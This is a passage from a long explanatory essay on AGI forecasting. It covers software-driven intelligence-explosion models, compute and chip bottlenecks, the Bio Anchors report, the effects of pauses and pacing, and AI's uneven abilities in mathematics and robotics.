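If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If q is 0.75 instead, the next doubling takes about 11% more time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which implies an average doubling time of about nine months. The table starts both cases from that doubling time.

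| Improvement in software | p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | Constant nine-month doublings | p = 0.6, q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 8.4 years | 15 years | 48 years |

When q is 0.5, the times for all future doublings add up to about 11 years, after which the formula gives software of infinite quality. Something the formula leaves out would stop progress before then.

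Eleven years seems slow for an explosion, but the nine-month doubling time comes from a human workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, estimate how many AI researchers one leading company could run. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

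If p is 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 63 times as fast and cut the time for the first doubling from nine months to about four days. Software would then improve a thousandfold in about ten weeks, even if q is 0.75 and the feedback loop is gradually fading. The formula therefore allows an enormous burst of progress without a runaway, if research needs only labour.

### Estimates of the returns

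In older industries, from farming to computer chips, the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown so fast that steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI software may be different. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate the ratio of p to q in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and a ratio above 1 means progress accelerates. The two cases in the table have ratios of 1.2 and 0.8.

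If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee that speed. In the accelerating case in the table, a tenfold rise takes about ten years. For it to take 1.5 years with the same p and q, the first doubling would have to take about six weeks. Chan and colleagues also say that the estimates are substantially uncertain because they rely on limited data and simplified models.

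Those estimates describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. They roughly calculate that, for that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about 4, while a 9% gain would multiply it by about 2.4.

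The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people tend to overestimate, so the true figure may be lower. But the estimate has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Some economists and technology writers expect diminishing returns to outweigh the gains from automating AI research. The blogger Noah Smith summarises their arguments in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. Ramez Naam made a similar case in September 2026 in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and added that there was no sign of acceleration yet. Signs of acceleration have since appeared, at least at Anthropic, but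 rising costs still weaken the case for runaway progress on a fixed supply of chips.

### While people still do part of the work

The formula also assumes that AI has replaced every researcher. Suppose that research consists of 100 equally demanding tasks and requires all of them. If AI takes over 90, the human staff can concentrate on the other ten, and research can go at most ten times as fast. Adding more AI researchers won't raise that limit. If AI learns nine of the remaining ten tasks, the limit rises to a hundred times the original speed.

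*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into the standard model by separating improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. A company could therefore have plenty of cheap AI labour and still wait for its staff to decide which project to pursue. The thousandfold increase in labour would arrive in stages as AI took over the remaining tasks.

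Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who built one of the first formal models of AI takeoff in 2023, has studied whether the tasks still done by humans would prevent an explosion. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, report that in principle they would not, if automation spreads quickly enough. In their model, AI also automates hardware research, so the result doesn't directly support an explosion through software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

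### Can more thinking make up for a shortage of chips?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers, however many there are, need chips to run their experiments. Better software can't manufacture chips, and new factories and data centres take years to build.

How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is well above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When it is near 0, the two have to grow together, like buses and bus drivers. A standard formula for combining them is:

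research input = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is compute for experiments, and both L and E start at 1. The next table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E.)

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

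In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using two models that gave opposite results. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. Their second model accounts for experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow. It puts σ close to 0, which means extra labour achieves very little without more chips. Their data on research compute and wages were limited, so the choice between the models rests mainly on how AI research works in practice.

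If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the first model is closer to the truth. They often can, as the Chinchilla researchers did when they used smaller training runs to plan a large one. Better researchers, human or AI, might find ways to extrapolate from still smaller runs. They could also waste fewer experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, and a company finds this out only by paying for the large run.

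Evidence from inside Anthropic slightly favours the optimists about software. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR reported no sign that a shortage of experimental compute or other inputs would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. But METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also concerns a company whose supply of chips is still growing, which is a much easier test than running a million automated researchers on a fixed supply.

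Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues say current training runs can last three months or more, so a company couldn't complete many generations of models in a year if it had to train each one from scratch. It could instead keep improving the same model through later stages of training, or shorten each run by making training more efficient. How much either would speed up progress is unknown.

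I find it hard to reconcile these limits with the four-day doublings that the labour-only formula produces.

### Would better AI research make AI better at everything?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter for most work. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, so a company could automate AI research and still have systems that are mediocre at running a hospital, even if they are very good at improving benchmark scores.

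Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do the job of Patel's video editor, so in a sense it is narrow too. Yet it does practically everything much better than GPT-3. Patel expects that if automated researchers made that much progress in a single year, the resulting system would be general in the way people are.

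The history of AI gives some support to the idea that methods developed for one task can help with others. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images as well. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple code, and became useful for much else.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in making AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a model can improve without cheating. Patel replied that good scores for general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found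 better ways to filter it and generate more, which didn't require expertise in law or medicine.

This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for jobs where success is hard to define. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helped, whereas progress in a field like biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

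Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects automated research to change less. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run training across many chips. That would make experiments much easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". On this view, the leading companies could speed up a great deal and still need the new ideas that critics of language models have been asking for.

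### From METR's figure to 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They start from the 1.7-fold speed-up they infer from METR's report on Anthropic, then extend several trends to estimate when AI could work without human researchers.

| Method | What it uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent growth in AI's judgement about which ideas to test | July or September 2027 |
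| Staff reports | Growth in how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The changing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per index point | The rising benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Superintelligence within about a year, if software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
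| Filtered model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Several of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The date based on staff reports could be too early, because people may exaggerate their gains. Much of the data behind the six dates comes from Anthropic, and an error in it would move several of them together, so their rough agreement on the year is weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be.

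The filtered model starts from the group's existing forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different values for unknowns such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues discarded the futures that didn't match METR's result and looked at when the remaining ones reached a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because that implied slower growth than in most of the remaining futures.

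Few futures passed the filter, because even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

Filtering helps if the model's structure was right but its numbers were wrong. If the structure was wrong, the remaining futures may match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was still mostly assisting people. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main result.

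Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Lifland's median forecast had been around 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for such a slowdown, so if progress is slower than forecast, it might be because they persuaded people.

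### Why Patel changed sides and Erdil did not

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and conceivably as early as 2027.

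Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has been much better at proving theorems than at asking deep questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more than a hundred proofs. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change improves the model, and doesn't need to know why.

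Patel also thinks many discoveries in AI come from combining existing ideas and testing them persistently. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has argued that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since researchers were already using attention, its central mechanism. An automated researcher could try many more combinations than a human could. Noah Smith quotes Patel's estimate that it would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and around the clock.

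The transformer looks easier to invent in hindsight. Models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to match a training method they hadn't seen. Patel's comparison with mathematics would be stronger if AI had already found something as useful as the transformer.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained the opposing view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. The main disagreement is whether AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. The kind of explosion Patel describes would require software to improve by many orders of magnitude before the feedback loop weakened, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10–20% chance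 in the next three years.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%, and expects automated researchers to quickly fix weaknesses such as needing too much data. He and Erdil therefore disagree less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. A forecaster who gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 and otherwise expects steady progress can easily have a median in 2040. Erdil's dates have also moved earlier. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades.

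### What LEAP's panel expected

In its fourth survey, run in November and December 2025, LEAP asked its panel about the early signs of an explosion, including coding ability and the value of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

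The five-year error is less bad than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the best earlier models had solved three between them. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

The business forecasts show more clearly that few panelists were counting on runaway progress. If AI could replace an AI company's researchers, the company might become far more valuable with far fewer employees. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. The median expert also gave only a 5% chance that three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2032.

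## Would slower growth in computing power delay AGI?

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used the growth of computing power to predict when AGI will arrive, partly because computing power is much easier to measure than intelligence. AI companies have recently increased theirs several-fold each year, but they probably can't keep doing so far beyond 2030. Some people conclude that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year will start to fall. Others worry that progress held back by a deliberate pause would build up, so that AGI would arrive more suddenly once the pause ended.

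### Forecasting AGI from the brain

The basic method is to estimate how much compute AGI needs, then work out when someone could afford it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the method to people who compared computers with the brain by operations per second. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used it to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted the late 2020s.

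In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate version for transformative AI. Cotra asked how much compute such a system would need for training as well as for running. Nobody knew, so the report used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors".

The lowest estimate of the computation needed to train an AGI is what a human brain does in a lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, took about 10^23 to train. The highest estimate counts the calculations in the brains of all the animals that lived while humans were evolving. Estimates for training a neural network comparable to a brain fall in between. They depend on how far ahead the AI has to plan, because a system that gets feedback only after acting for a year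 needs far more compute per lesson than one that gets it within seconds.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. She then projected how much companies would spend, how quickly compute would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three gives growth in "effective compute". If a company has four times as much compute and its algorithms need half as much, its effective compute is eight times as large.

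The result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, according to Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). By 2022, Cotra's own median had moved to 2040.

### One bad input

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the boom in data centres and AI's steady improvement as compute grew. But the report predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching that level would take almost 22 years at the predicted rate and less than 12 at the actual rate.

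Most of the error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold. The assumption came mainly from a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra then reduced that rate, reasoning that progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy savings. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input that had received the least attention.

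*Takeoff speeds update* put newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the report and got a date of around 2030 for full automation of the economy. Many current forecasts agree, but that doesn't show the anchors were right, since they can only be tested when AGI arrives. The lifetime anchor already looks too low, at least for today's methods. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations, 500 times the lifetime figure above.

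Critics disagree about whether Cotra's mistake was a bad number or a bad method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that averaging guesses about something nobody understands won't produce a good estimate, and that a new kind of AI would probably arrive well before 2050. Alexander replies that no new kind of AI has arrived and that compute has remained a good guide, but he accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

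*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* sides with Yudkowsky. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel, but it fails if one of the quantities is irrelevant to the answer. The post's example is the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of the brains of tiny worms called nematodes. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except a human brain that plans hours to days ahead would hardly change the forecast. This is a fair defence of the date, but it also suggests that the other anchors added little.

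A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had led Cotra towards a date that sounded reasonable. Alexander doubted it, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed and the date would still have been too late if its result had been rounded the other way. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update gave about five other reasons for an earlier date, so the model did allow some choice. Whatever the cause, the report was overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, pointed out that it used single values for growth rates that were very uncertain. A range that included threefold algorithmic progress would have given early dates much more weight.

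### What could slow compute down?

Cotra underestimated growth, but a forecaster who assumes that recent growth will continue for decades could overestimate it.

Todd gives the fullest version of the argument about 2030 in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. AI improves as companies add compute and researchers, so AGI is most likely to arrive while both are growing fastest. Companies can probably keep up the pace until about 2028. After that, four inputs become difficult to increase:

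- **Money.** Large technology companies can already afford data centres that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars.
- **Chips.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Companies have been able to expand AI quickly by taking that capacity from phones, but they can double AI's share only once more. Further growth requires new factories, and those need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.
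- **Power.** AI chips could use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase would take that to 40%.
- **Researchers.** OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady progress needs an ever-larger workforce, and the supply of talented people will eventually run short.

Chips look like the tightest limit. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough chipmaking machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, compute would grow a little over 1.5-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3). Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

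The world's chip supply is already growing more slowly than it did just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant.

The leading AI companies have avoided much of this slowdown by taking a larger share of the supply. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continued and Anthropic matched OpenAI's, a combined share of 20% would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, the two companies'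 compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply of chips.

Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of what the world economy produces now. You thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. But You doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, because companies would still be adding better chips every year, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

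Long construction times also slow growth in computing power. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. That would delay OpenAI's first trillion-dollar stock of computing equipment from around 2030 to around 2035.

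The leading companies have not slowed down much so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's threefold. Another Epoch study, summarised in the *Epoch impact report 2025*, found that the obstacles to continuing the trend until 2030 could probably be overcome. The case for expecting a slowdown is therefore much stronger for the early 2030s than for the next two years.

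### How much less likely would AGI become?

A simple calculation shows why slower growth matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the compute used to train the largest models has a 5% chance of producing AGI. Nobody has measured the actual chance.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings a year. If each doubling has a 5% chance of producing AGI, the chance of getting through a year without it is 0.95^2.3, or 89%, so the chance of AGI that year is about 11%. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, there are only 0.58 doublings a year, and the chance falls to about 3%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, there is an even chance that it will take more than about six further years at the faster rate, or more than about 23 at the slower one.

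If growth in compute slows to a steady 1.5-fold a year, the chance of AGI falls to 3% in each year that begins without it, but doesn't keep falling. The popular version of the claim, that AGI becomes steadily less likely after 2030, requires growth to keep slowing, or some other reason for pessimism. One such reason is that companies would have used hundreds of times more compute by then without reaching AGI, which would suggest that their methods lacked something essential. But if AI in 2030 could do almost every office job, the next doubling of compute might have far more than a 5% chance of producing AGI.

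Todd's own rough probabilities imply a fairly gentle decline in the yearly chance of transformative AI. They are 40% for its arrival within the next few years, 30% for its arrival after that but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If "the next few years" means by the end of 2029, the chance is about 15% a year until then and about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, it would still have even odds of arriving in the following six years. Todd warns that the percentages could easily move by 25 points.

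### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

The calculation above leaves out algorithms, which were responsible for most of Cotra's error. If they kept improving threefold a year, they could make up for much of the slowdown in chips. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms and test them.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens if only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. In its model, an AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. So if compute doubles half as often, the time horizon does too.

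They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The 2033 date looks too late because it was extrapolated from the older seven-month doubling time. At the recent pace, AI would reach month-long tasks before the slowdown had much effect. The slowdown would delay longer tasks much more. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time in the model would rise from 4.3 months to almost 15. Progressing from one-month tasks to tasks of 125 working years, a possible threshold for an automated coder, would then take 13 years instead of just under four.

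The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used similar methods at several sizes. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts, though with some levelling off for the largest language models. This supports the link between training compute and the length of tasks AI can complete, but it doesn't test the more important assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows.

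The next table shows how much depends on that assumption. It applies the same illustrative 5% to each doubling of effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, so the yearly chances are higher than in the earlier example.

| Situation | Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Chance of AGI per year | Even-odds wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | 5-fold | 3-fold | 18% | 3.5 years |
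| Only compute slows | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 11% | 6 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 5% | 14 years |

The slowdown cuts the yearly chance of AGI by less than half if progress in algorithms doesn't need more compute, and by almost three-quarters if it depends on compute completely. The actual drop is probably somewhere in between, since small experiments can replace only some of the large ones.

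### Can automation or revenue keep growth going?

Automated research would remove the shortage of human researchers, but it would still need chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that software improves itself without more chips, and say their forecast would no longer apply if that began. A slowdown in compute therefore matters most if AI hasn't automated research by about 2030.

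Revenue could help with almost everything else. The leading AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, and Todd calculates that their revenue had been growing 5.5-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. Companies earning that much could build their own power stations, or pay two or three times the usual price for electricity, which is only a small part of the cost of running AI. They could also pay for chip factories, since TSMC's capital spending over the past five years was only about $150 billion.

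But it takes years to turn money into chips. Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although old chips normally get cheaper. Customers wanted more compute than the industry could supply, and the number of chip-printing machines was growing by only 20% a year. If a new factory takes four to five years to build, one ordered in 2027 will start producing chips in 2031 or 2032. So revenue may shorten the slowdown but not prevent it.

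Revenue also has to keep coming in. By June 2026 the five biggest cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Alexander guesses that a loss of investor confidence would delay AGI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed companies' data centres and hire their researchers. A reader objected that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so the compute added each year would stop growing. Alexander's guess is more plausible if AGI is already close when a crash happens, since existing data centres might then be enough.

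### Would a pause make AGI arrive more suddenly?

Companies use all the chips they can get during an accidental slowdown, whereas in a pause they would stop training more powerful models while they still had the means to continue. The overhang argument is that chips and ideas would pile up during the pause, and companies would use them all at once when it ended.

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years, while every year the stock of chips triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. When the ban ends, companies have nine times the compute and need only a ninth as much for the same result, so they have 81 times the effective compute. They could make two years of progress in one training run lasting a few months. The pause would have delayed AGI very little, and society would have less time to notice danger signs in intermediate models.

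This works only if the pause affects nothing but training. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to bring in more revenue. If models stopped improving, companies could still sell the existing ones, but revenue would grow more slowly and investors would have less reason to pay for new factories. A treaty could also limit chip production directly.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow too. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a company must spend compute training a new model to benefit from an algorithmic improvement. During a pause, researchers could try ideas on small models but couldn't find out which ones worked on large models. They would have to do that testing after the pause before they could use all the ideas they had accumulated.

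If the pause cut growth in chips to 1.5-fold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency to 1.3-fold, effective compute would rise about fourfold in two years instead of 81-fold. A fourfold rise normally takes roughly seven months. There would still be a jump when the pause ended, but it would be much smaller, and AGI would come about 17 months later than without the pause.

The outcome would be different if the pause were only partly enforced. If a rival outside the agreement started with a tenth of the leaders' training compute and increased it fivefold a year, it would catch up with the paused companies in about 17 months. The rival would then have the most powerful models, and progress at the frontier would resume without a sudden jump. The leaders would still have an overhang of unused chips, which they might rush to use once they saw they were falling behind.

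A pause could therefore make the arrival of AGI more abrupt, depending on what the pause covers. A long ban on large training runs, with no limit on chips or research, carries the most risk of this. If the ban also limited chip production, it would mostly delay AGI.

### What would pacing do to the dates?

Some people in the industry want to control the speed of development without necessarily stopping it. Wiblin lists *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop tools for doing so. Any delay to AGI would depend on the rules that governments or companies used these tools to enforce.

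A compulsory wait between models would change fast forecasts much more than slow ones. Suppose a company had to wait 90 days before each much stronger model could help build the next. If AGI were four generations away, the three waits between them would add nine months, a small delay for someone who expects AGI in 2045. But if automated research could otherwise produce ten generations in a year, the nine waits would add more than two years, and progress would be much more gradual.

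A limit on how capable models may be would delay AGI for as long as it stayed below the level of AGI. It could also create an overhang, because companies might keep buying chips, expecting the limit to rise. Raising the limit in small steps would release the stored-up progress gradually, if every company with enough chips to exceed it obeyed it.

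## Has AGI already arrived, given how uneven AI's abilities are?

Some people think AGI already exists, so it is too late to delay it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

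The claim that AGI has already arrived is hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven. Models that can solve famous problems in mathematics may still be worse than most people at getting a bathroom redecorated. Researchers noticed a similar pattern decades before language models existed. If their explanation is right, it would help predict which missing abilities will delay AGI.

### Moravec's paradox

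In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. The idea that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move. People use these skills unconsciously, so they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still slow and clumsy at it. It is therefore much easier for a machine to match people at algebra than at catching a ball.

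This explains why people are so good at old skills, but it gives less reason to think those skills are hard to build into machines. When Moravec wrote, engineers expected to work out how a skill operates and then program it. Developers now mostly train a network on examples, so the supply of examples may matter more than the age of the skill.

### What AI has done in mathematics

AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026 fit the paradox. In September AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and was the first Millennium Prize problem solved by a machine. On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. By then AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems in under three months, according to Hindustan Times'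 *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. Anthropic reported that in August Claude tried to settle the hypothesis and failed, but produced a new partial result in the attempt.

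The successful attempt took Levent Alpöge and Claude about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and did a growing share of the work. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, though Alpöge does not yet understand all of it.

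So AI can be superhuman in a demanding field before it is general. Chess programs were a weak example of this because they could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes code, summarises contracts and answers email. AGI won't arrive until the weakest necessary ability is good enough, and by then the system will probably be far better than people at most other things. The first AGI may therefore look more like a superintelligence whose last few weaknesses have just been fixed than like a capable colleague.

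### Robots, errands and learning a job

Physical skills are much further behind. Robots still have little data to learn from, and those that plan with world models manage only short, specific tasks. Metaculus users expect "general AI", which unlike "weakly general AI" has to assemble a model car, to arrive about three years after the weaker kind. Self-driving cars are the big exception, since Waymo's already carry passengers on ordinary roads.

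The paradox also seems to apply to some mental work. In early 2026, Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, listed things at which AI was still worse than almost everyone:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around visually, whether on a website or with a drone
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, for instance while running a vending machine
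- learning from experience over periods longer than about a week

Parts of this list quickly became outdated. OpenAI says Astra can fill out a draft tax return and lay out a circuit board, and a demonstration video showed it booking a tennis court while doing other jobs. METR found that recent models can finish software tasks that take people a working week.

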